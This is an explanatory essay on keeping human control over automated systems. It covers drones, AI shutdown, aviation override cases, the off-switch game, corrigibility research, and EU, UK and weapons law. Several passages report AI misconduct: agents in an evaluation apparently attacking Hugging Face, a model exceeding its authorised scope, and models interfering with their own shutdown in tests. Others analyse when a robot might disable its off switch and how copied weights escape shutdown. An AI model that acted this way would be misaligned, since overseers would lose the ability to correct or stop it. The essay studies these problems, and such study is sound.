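Jamming therefore gives engineers a reason to move more decisions on board. With "last-mile navigation", a person selects the target and software steers the final stretch without a stable link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, estimates that this makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. The Decoder reports that the hit rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent without the software to 70 to 80 per cent with it. One or two drones can then achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. CSIS relied on interviews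 with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in high numbers. But one company sells a navigation module for $50 to $100, and even a much smaller gain would justify that price.

People still make important decisions about these drones. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a human choosing the target before the software takes over. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still needed guidance from an operator and generally some communication with that person. According to The Decoder, no system in use handles the whole sequence from identifying a target to striking it.

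Engineers made the drone less dependent on its operator because the enemy was trying to disable it by cutting the link. With a working link, the pilot can steer away at the last moment if she sees a civilian next to the target. Once the link is gone and the software is steering, she can't intervene before impact.

Being able to cut off something a system needs gives people control only if the system stops without it. A wired emergency stop halts the machine if the wire breaks. A robotaxi that loses its connection should pull over. A drone that loses its link can land, turn back or carry on to its target, depending on what its designers chose. Designers have good military reasons to make it carry on, but then nobody, including their own side, can stop the drone by cutting the link.

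### What a large AI model needs

The weights of an AI model, the numbers that training adjusts, are a file that does nothing until a computer runs it. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and fast networks. It also takes technicians to replace failed parts, engineers to restart crashed software, and funding for all of this. The next generation of chips comes from factories that have long supply chains and need funding too.

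Some of these needs are much more urgent than others. A data centre that loses electricity stops as soon as its batteries and generators run out, while a shortage of chips takes years to stop it. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 35 per cent would still work after ten years. Withholding chips can therefore keep a developer from building larger models, but it is a poor way to stop a model that is already running.

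A model can't compute without power, and many people have concluded from these physical needs that we can always switch an AI system off. But switching it off also takes someone who notices a reason to act, has access to the system, is willing to accept the losses a shutdown would cause, and can reach every copy.

An operator can take days to notice that its own system needs to be stopped. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI didn't find out that its agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended, and then moved to contain them.

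**Access.** A developer can normally stop a model on its own computers within minutes, but outsiders have less control. A power company could disconnect a data centre, though generators would keep it running for a while, and the same building might host a hospital's records. A city that wanted a model stopped might only be able to phone the company and ask, as San Francisco's mayor did with Waymo.

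OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted cybersecurity evaluations involving outside parties and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

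In September OpenAI went further and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. Press Trust of India linked the pause to an incident during a training run on 20 September, while Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

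These cases are good evidence that a developer can stop despite competition, since both companies accepted expensive delays to new models. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and most of the pauses covered training or testing rather than products that customers already relied on.

Stopping a widely used product would be harder to justify on suspicion alone. Suppose a one-day shutdown costs a company $50 million, and a real fault would cause $10 billion of damage. The shutdown is worth it if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 0.5 per cent. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it will wait until the chance reaches 5 per cent. A shutdown also does more harm as hospitals, banks and public offices come to depend on the model, so a warning that once justified a shutdown may later be too weak.

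Shutting down a model completely means reaching every copy of it. Training a model can take months and a huge data centre, but copying it is quick. If its weights fill one terabyte, a copy takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the weights, so two ordinary AI servers with eight chips apiece might be enough to run the model. Cutting the power to the data centre that trained it would not stop a copy running elsewhere. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they can't recall those copies afterwards.

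Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considered the worst case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), in which a harmful system has already spread to computers around the world. He examined shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and releasing specialised AI to fight the harmful system. He concluded that these tools might not work and could do immense damage. A worldwide internet shutdown would interrupt payments, hospitals and emergency services, and might stop the people responding to the crisis from coordinating.

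No system is known to have spread in this way, and Vermeer's scenario doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is. But it does show that the last condition can fail even if the other three hold. By the time everyone agrees that a system must stop and is willing to accept the consequences, there may be no way to shut it down without shutting down other systems too. Less disruptive options, such as restricting who can copy the weights, have to be used earlier.

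### Could an AI system do without people?

People could lose this kind of control altogether if AI systems learned to maintain the power stations, factories and data centres they run on. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes how that might happen. In the first stage, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. In the second, robots take over the physical work, including building more robots. A third, more speculative stage is based on much smaller machines.

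People could halt the first stage by refusing to work, but not the second, because the system would no longer need their labour. They might still own the factories or control them by law or force. Today's systems are far from the second stage. Software that writes most of a company's code cannot replace a failed electrical transformer, and making advanced chips takes thousands of specialised suppliers and much practical skill. It is uncertain how quickly robots could learn such work, and Hadshar and Davidson's stages are a forecast.

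An AI system could become very hard to switch off long before then, because it can depend on people without depending on any particular person's consent. Waymo's fleet cannot run without mechanics, but if one mechanic objects and resigns, the company can hire another. Similarly, a profitable AI system would need electricity and repairs every day, and it would get them as long as enough people were willing to sell them. Anyone who wanted to stop it would have to persuade the suppliers to give up the business, or find a government that could order them to.

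## Who should prevail when the person and the machine disagree?

Final authority is the power, built into a system's design, to prevail when the person and the machine disagree. In any disagreement at least one of them is wrong, and the designer has already decided whose mistake can take effect. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from aviation, where designers have faced it for decades and investigators have reconstructed what happened second by second.

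### Hard limits and soft limits

An airliner can stall if its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, and it can break if the pilot pulls up too hard. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the control surfaces, so software can keep the aircraft within safe limits. In normal operation, Airbus's software limits the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, speed, pitch, bank and load factor, which is lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight (Airbus, 2023). The pilot can fly as she likes within these hard limits, but the machine has final authority because the aircraft will not exceed them however hard she pulls.

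That authority depends on the state of the aircraft. According to Airbus, the protections survive any single failure, but certain combinations of failures can disable some or all of them. The pilot then has final authority when the aircraft is hardest to fly, which is another example of the irony Bainbridge described.

Boeing chose soft limits. Aviation Today (1999) reports that warnings sound and the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a threshold, but she can pull through it and exceed the usual 2.5 g if there is a mountain ahead. Ron Rogers, an Airbus A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for a pilots' union, acknowledged that pulling more than 3.8 g may damage the structure, but said that hitting the ground would do more damage.

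With the extra force, an aircraft loses less height when pulling out of a dive. It follows a curve with a radius of v² ÷ ((n − 1) × 9.81), where v is its speed in metres per second and n its load factor. At 150 metres per second, the radius is about 1,530 metres at 2.5 g and 820 metres at 3.8 g. By this rough calculation, an aircraft pulling out of a 20-degree dive loses about 92 metres of height at 2.5 g and 49 metres at 3.8 g, a difference of 43 metres that could be enough to clear a ridge.

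To benefit from being able to exceed the limit, however, the pilot has to judge the pull correctly while frightened. If she pulls too gently, she gets less g than a hard limit would have given her, and if she pulls too hard, she may stall or break the aircraft. With hard limits, she can pull the stick all the way back at once. Being able to exceed the limit is also useless at low speed, because an aircraft can't produce even 2.5 g below about 1.6 times its stalling speed. The choice therefore depends on which is more common: emergencies in which a pilot needs to exceed the limit and does so skilfully, or emergencies in which she would exceed it by mistake.

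Accident figures don't settle whether the pilot or the machine should prevail. Airbus says that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89 per cent in the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. But newer aircraft differ from older ones in other ways too, and Airbus names Boeing's 777 and 787 among the aircraft that now have such protection. The figure supports having limits, but it does not compare hard limits with soft ones. SKYbrary's *SE040*, which describes a measure to reduce fatal loss-of-control accidents, asks for protection on new aeroplanes "using hard or soft limits" and leaves open who should have final authority.

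### When the pilots have to win every time

Pilots can also end up working against software without understanding what it is doing. On 26 April 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions. The study that followed, FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. But its team also often heard about automation surprising crews, who asked questions such as "What is it doing now?"

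Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's page *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which lowered the nose automatically to prevent a stall. A faulty sensor caused MCAS to lower the nose when the aircraft was in no danger of stalling.

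The captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). Each time, he adjusted the aircraft's trim in the opposite direction. This stopped MCAS only temporarily (Fortune, 2018). In about the last 30 seconds, the flight data seem to show weaker corrections, and the aircraft lost about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) in some 20 seconds.

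The Lion Air pilots formally had final authority, because a checklist procedure could have stopped MCAS from operating. The final report faulted the first officer for not following it, but the crew did not know that MCAS existed. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing had assumed a crew would deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds, and that its simulator tests never covered repeated MCAS activation. Drivers in takeover experiments needed almost three seconds on average to start responding, even though most of them expected to take over.

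The pilots' usual means of correction also worked only temporarily, because MCAS could start again after each use. An emergency stop on a factory machine, by contrast, stays in force until someone resets it. The captain had to succeed every time, and a brief failure near the end was enough to lose the aircraft. A right to override is much less useful if the person has to keep using it against a system they have never heard of.

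The crash had other causes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the final report. Similar faults had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, and the airline's maintenance staff had not grounded it. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia within five months, and Malaysiakini reports that authorities then grounded the model worldwide. The Lion Air case is evidence that software relying on a false reading needs a lasting override, and that pilots must know about it, but with so many causes it is poor evidence that pilots always judge better than software.

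### Two orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet (11,000 metres) near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers.

TCAS picks up signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At that height, it warns the crew when 48 seconds remain and tells them how to avoid the other aircraft when 35 seconds remain. The two aircraft's systems coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves.

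The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent |
| 34 | | The captain begins to descend |
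| 33 | A copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb; the descent continues | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

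The two aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. All 71 people on board died. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on an aviation company's blog, also quotes the BFU's finding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

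The Tupolev crew had no clear rule for choosing between the controller's instructions and those from TCAS. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions to either crew. He was working alone at two workstations while technicians carried out maintenance. He had no direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres for most of the preceding minutes, and he lacked the visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

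The BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS precedence in November 2003, according to MiGFlug. This ranking makes sense even if controllers usually judge traffic well, because in the last half minute the two TCAS units coordinate their orders directly, while a controller who doesn't know those orders can unintentionally cancel one of them.

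The rule ranks the machine above the controller, but the pilot still moves the controls and can refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger the aircraft. She can also disobey the rule. In June 2011 two aircraft came within 50 feet (15 metres) vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew had followed TCAS at first and then followed the controller, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum. The rule had been clear for eight years, but it had not removed the habit of obeying the controller. The BFU had also recommended sending TCAS orders automatically to controllers' screens, which would give controllers a chance to stop contradicting them.

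### A machine that takes over and can be overruled

Final authority can also depend on what the person can do at the time. Auto GCAS, an automatic system in some American fighter jets, prevents them from flying into the ground. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) describes how it works on the F-16. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it clears the terrain. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

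The system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the second requirement lets pilots fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without the system stepping in. The system must activate only when a collision is imminent, and it returns control to the pilot after the recovery.

If the system acts only at the last moment, it is easier to decide who should prevail. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up by then, so her not doing so is evidence that she can't or doesn't realise she needs to. If she then cancels the recovery, that suggests she is conscious and has a reason. In one case Shapiro describes, a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the system recovered the aircraft less than four seconds before it would have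 hit the ground. He could not have used an override, and he would have died if the system had needed his approval.

Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes, with 24 deaths, of the kind that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent. Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in testing that ended in 2010. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, later credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves since late 2014. These figures come from the system's developers, but an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have crashed without it.

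AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. One remaining danger is that a disoriented pilot may think a correct recovery is wrong and cancel it. The designers accepted that risk so that a pilot who is right can always override the system.

### The off-switch game

In all these systems, people decided in advance who would prevail. A more flexible machine might work out for itself when to defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a machine would have a reason to defer.

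In their model, a robot is considering an action with value U to a person. If the action helps her, U is positive, and if it harms her, U is negative. The robot's goal is to produce as much value for her as possible, but it does not know U and has only a set of probabilities for it. It has three options:

- **Act:** it bypasses the person, for example by disabling its off switch, and the result is U.
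- **Switch itself off:** the result is 0.
- **Defer:** it announces the action and waits. The result is U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

A person who always judges correctly allows the helpful actions and stops the harmful ones.

| Robot's choice | Result if the action helps | Result if the action harms |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U, a gain | U, a loss |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
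| Defer to a person who judges correctly | U, a gain | 0 |

In the first column, deferring equals acting and beats switching off. In the second, it equals switching off and beats acting. Because deferring is never worse in either column, it can't be worse on average, whatever probabilities the robot assigns to them. In symbols, where E means the expected (probability-weighted average) value:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

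The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. If the robot assigns some probability to both columns, deferring is strictly better. The person's decision works like free information about whether the action is good, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

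- Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring has an advantage of 6 only because her decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected value of deferring would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off. That average can't exceed the better of the two, so the robot would have no reason to protect the switch.

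### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 6 ÷ 14, or about 0.43, so it is still worth asking a person who is only slightly better than a coin toss.

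If the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, acting yields 7 and deferring yields 9 − 11e, so deferring is better only when e is below 2 ÷ 11, or about 0.18. The last row of the table shows a robot that is almost certain.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer, no errors | Defer only if errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
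| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |

A confident robot has less to gain from deferring to a person, so it takes fewer human errors to make deferring a bad choice. A robot that is certain it knows U never gains by deferring, and it loses whenever it expects the person to make a mistake.

The kind of mistake a person makes also matters. Suppose she stops only 13.6 per cent of bad actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and never stops a good one. For the first robot, deferring would yield 6 − 0.864 × 8, or about −0.9, so it should switch itself off. For the second, deferring would yield about 7.3, slightly better than acting. A confident robot therefore loses almost nothing, apart from the time spent waiting, by deferring to someone who approves nearly everything. It would have a reason to bypass her if it expected her to stop good actions.

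Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] measures how sharply that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her choices closely follow the action's value. The second term is the expected loss from overruling the robot at random.

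A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shows the limits of deference. The car's task is clear and the child can't judge whether the car is doing it correctly, so giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. A robotaxi that refuses a remote agent's path because a cyclist is in the way also has better information than the agent. The same reasoning applies to Auto GCAS. When the aircraft needs to pull up, an unconscious pilot's error rate is close to 100 per cent, while a pilot who deliberately cancels a recovery is probably wrong much less often.

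### What if the machine is wrong about what people want?

The robot decides whether to defer using its own probability estimates, which may be wrong. If it is overconfident, it can bypass the person when her judgment would help most. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 that the action is good, but the robot's estimate is 0.99, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting yields 9.7 on average and deferring only about 8.9, so it acts. At the probability of 0.6 that the evidence supports, acting yields −2 on average and deferring yields 4.6.

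More uncertainty is only a partial remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is too uncertain about what people want is safe to correct but produces little value, and that it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, but designers have to match the two without being able to write down exactly what people want.

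An even more basic objection is that the result assumes a robot already trying to serve the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem. A robot with some other goal may also be uncertain how well an action would serve that goal, but it would have no reason to treat the person's decision as evidence of this. It would keep its off switch only if being switched off did not interfere with its goal.

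The robot may also stop deferring once it has learned enough. In the model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot may prefer to disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as depending on both where the robot can get information and how well its confidence matches the facts.

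A person watching from outside can't easily tell whether a robot's confidence is justified, and a confident robot would bypass her either way. This is a problem for the reply that a robot which has really learned what people want should need fewer corrections, as an experienced employee does. Even a robot with the right goal may resist being switched off if it has information she lacks and expects her to press the off switch by mistake. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites Garber and colleagues' generalisation of the off-switch game, in which this happens. The problem is likely to grow as machines come to know more than the people who supervise them.

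### Can a machine accept shutdown without agreeing?

An off switch is most valuable when the machine's judgement is faulty, so some researchers have looked for designs in which the machine accepts shutdown regardless of its own judgement. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues called agents "corrigible" if they tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off. The researchers also wanted such agents to repair broken safety measures, including shutdown buttons.

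One of their approaches makes the agent indifferent to shutdown by compensating it. If finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0, the designer adds 10 to the value of shutdown. The agent then gains nothing by disabling the shutdown button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the agent's total value by 1, the agent does better by leaving it broken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this approach at best makes a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, whereas uncertainty about U gives it a positive reason to keep the switch working.

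In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a related problem, how interruptions affect what a machine learns. Suppose a delivery robot has a route worth 10 and another worth 8, but a person often stops it on the better route to let schoolchildren pass. If the robot learns from what it earned there, it may come to avoid that route, and so avoid being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods prevent this because they value each step by the best action available next, even if an interruption forced a different one. With some restrictions on how often interruptions occur, the robot learns the same behaviour as it would have without them. This doesn't settle whether a robot that can plan ahead would let a person interrupt it.

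*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every situation of a broad class. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order, with safety above the task. If an agent instead adds up its rewards and gets 100 for obeying a shutdown command, it will disobey when a task offers 101. With a strict order, no task reward is large enough to make it disobey. Auto GCAS's requirements are similarly ordered, with doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing a collision third.

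*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to change any goal so that the agent accepts updates and shuts down on command, without preventing or causing the command. Unlike the off-switch game, this method does not require a robot that already wants what people want. If the goal is bad, though, the person still has to notice and send the command in time.

Researchers also disagree about what rules a machine should follow on being shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and not to try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to shut down to specified circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. It also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent that discovers its actions are leading to catastrophe should perhaps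 encourage people to stop it. Someone still has to decide which shutdown requests count, and the machine has to recognise them correctly.

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2023) add that the agent should keep people informed enough to request shutdown when it would help, and that the shutdown should do no harm. MCAS would have failed the first requirement, since the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. A walking robot that falls on someone when its power goes off fails the second.

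Most of this theory describes agents with explicit goals and probabilities, which developers do not write into a trained language model. According to *The Veto Variable*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable. This needs to be tested in experiments. Some advanced AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, including tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites.

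## What does the law require of the person in the loop, and who is blamed?

Designers decide whether a person can overrule a machine, but lawmakers can require them to allow it. The law also determines who is punished or pays compensation when nobody stops the machine in time. Office software, cars and weapons each have their own rules.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The person with that task must be able to:

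- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The duties fall on two organisations, not on the person who oversees the system. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. The provider must build in the necessary controls and information or specify measures for the deployer to take. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

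Suppose an employer buys software that ranks 400 job applicants and gives a trained recruiter four hours to check the ranking. She can reject any result and switch the software off, but she has only 36 seconds for each applicant. The provider may have met every requirement on the list. Whether the employer has met its own depends on whether the "support" required by Article 26 includes enough time, which the article does not specify. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that she must catch.

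Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security problems with agents approved more actions without close review. A stronger provision covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. If each checker wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9 per cent. The second check adds much less if the same blurry photograph misleads them both.

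No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

A typical coding agent is not high-risk unless somebody uses it for a listed purpose, such as screening applicants. The Act excludes military systems and leaves road vehicles mainly to the rules for approving them for sale.

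### Who is the driver when nobody is at the wheel?

Traffic law traditionally assumes that every car has a driver, whom the police can stop and fine. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities among three parties:

- The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the car drives.
- The user-in-charge sits where she could take control while the car drives itself. Prosecutors cannot charge her with offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding, but she must still make sure that it is insured.
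- On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the vehicle and deals with problems such as breakdowns.

The user-in-charge loses her immunity if the car asks her to take over and she does not do so within the time allowed. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have met this definition because it had an operator on the loop. A robotaxi with a remote assistant who only answers questions could meet it, but not while a remote person was steering. In June 2025 the government said it would put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and allow pilot services from spring 2026.

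UN rules mostly cover what the vehicle must be able to do. Regulation No. 157 applies to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as stopping with its hazard lights on. Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in experiments, though some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed more than twenty seconds. The car must handle a sudden danger of collision itself. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation covering automated driving systems more generally and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, manufacturers must make a documented case that the system is safe and keep monitoring it after release.

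Since 2022, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has treated its requirement for a driver as met when an automated system complies with national law, so each country decides who is responsible for the driving.

In California, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Read literally, this could mean a passenger who presses a button to start the ride, though legislators are unlikely to have intended that. Since July 2026, a later law has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator for traffic offences, which is why Waymo received the school bus citations in Austin.

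| Rules | Who answers for the driving when nobody is at the wheel | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorised self-driving entity; a licensed operator oversees the journey | Government plan: fully in effect in the second half of 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Not specified; national law decides | In force for Level 3 lane-keeping |
| California | Whoever engages the technology; police notices go to the manufacturer | Notices possible since July 2026 |
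| Texas | The owner of the driving system | In force |
| US model law for states (2019) | A company that registers as the "automated driving provider" | A proposal that each state can adopt |

The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, told Google in 2016 that it would treat the driving system as the "driver" when applying certain vehicle safety standards. That helped determine which equipment a car without a steering wheel needs, but a person or company would still have to pay any fine.

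None of these rules clearly makes a remote assistant the driver. California's 2018 testing regulations do describe a remote operator, who engages and monitors the vehicle, can talk to its passengers, and must hold the right class of driving licence. When Senator Markey questioned the robotaxi companies in February 2026, no federal standard governed where remote staff work, which licence they hold or how many vehicles each may serve. Markey and Carter's objections to overseas staff concern location and licensing, and Cummings's proposal for mandatory backup operations concerns the number of vehicles per person. Rules on these points would regulate the company's service without making the assistant the driver.

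### Judgment or control over weapons

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires the US Department of Defense to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve each target or to be able to recall the weapon, but senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

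Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British advocacy group Article 36 introduced. Puscas considers it more precise because it refers to control over critical decisions about lethal force, but adds that its legal meaning remains ambiguous. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civil society groups and many governments want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without such control or that target people.

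Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle over ten square kilometres for two hours and destroy any enemy radar it finds. She has studied the area and expects no civilians near the radars. After 90 minutes, a bus full of refugees stops beside one of them. If the requirement is only that she exercise judgment, she may have met it before launch. If she must have control throughout the operation, somebody has to be able to see the bus and call off the attack. A third possibility is to limit the mission to ten minutes, so that what she knew at launch is still likely to be true when the drone strikes.

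The difference between human control and human judgment is central to the talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Varella (2026), a campaigner, reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella also reports the alleged wording of OpenAI's contract with the US military, which rules out letting its AI independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the policy requires only judgment, that clause may rule out very little.

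In September, delegates argued about whether "judgement" or "control" should come first. The starting draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair suggested "control and human judgment". The table gives several delegations' positions. Most come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript. Russia's comes from a later meeting, covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

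| Delegation | Position |
|---|---|
| Israel | Supported the new order, because the old one could suggest continuous human control over the weapon |
| United Kingdom | Supported it, because human judgment is essential but people are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful |
| Canada | Preferred the old order but could accept the new one if people still determine how much control is needed |
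| Singapore | Objected to a proposal that people be able to act on their judgment throughout the operation, because air defence may leave only seconds |
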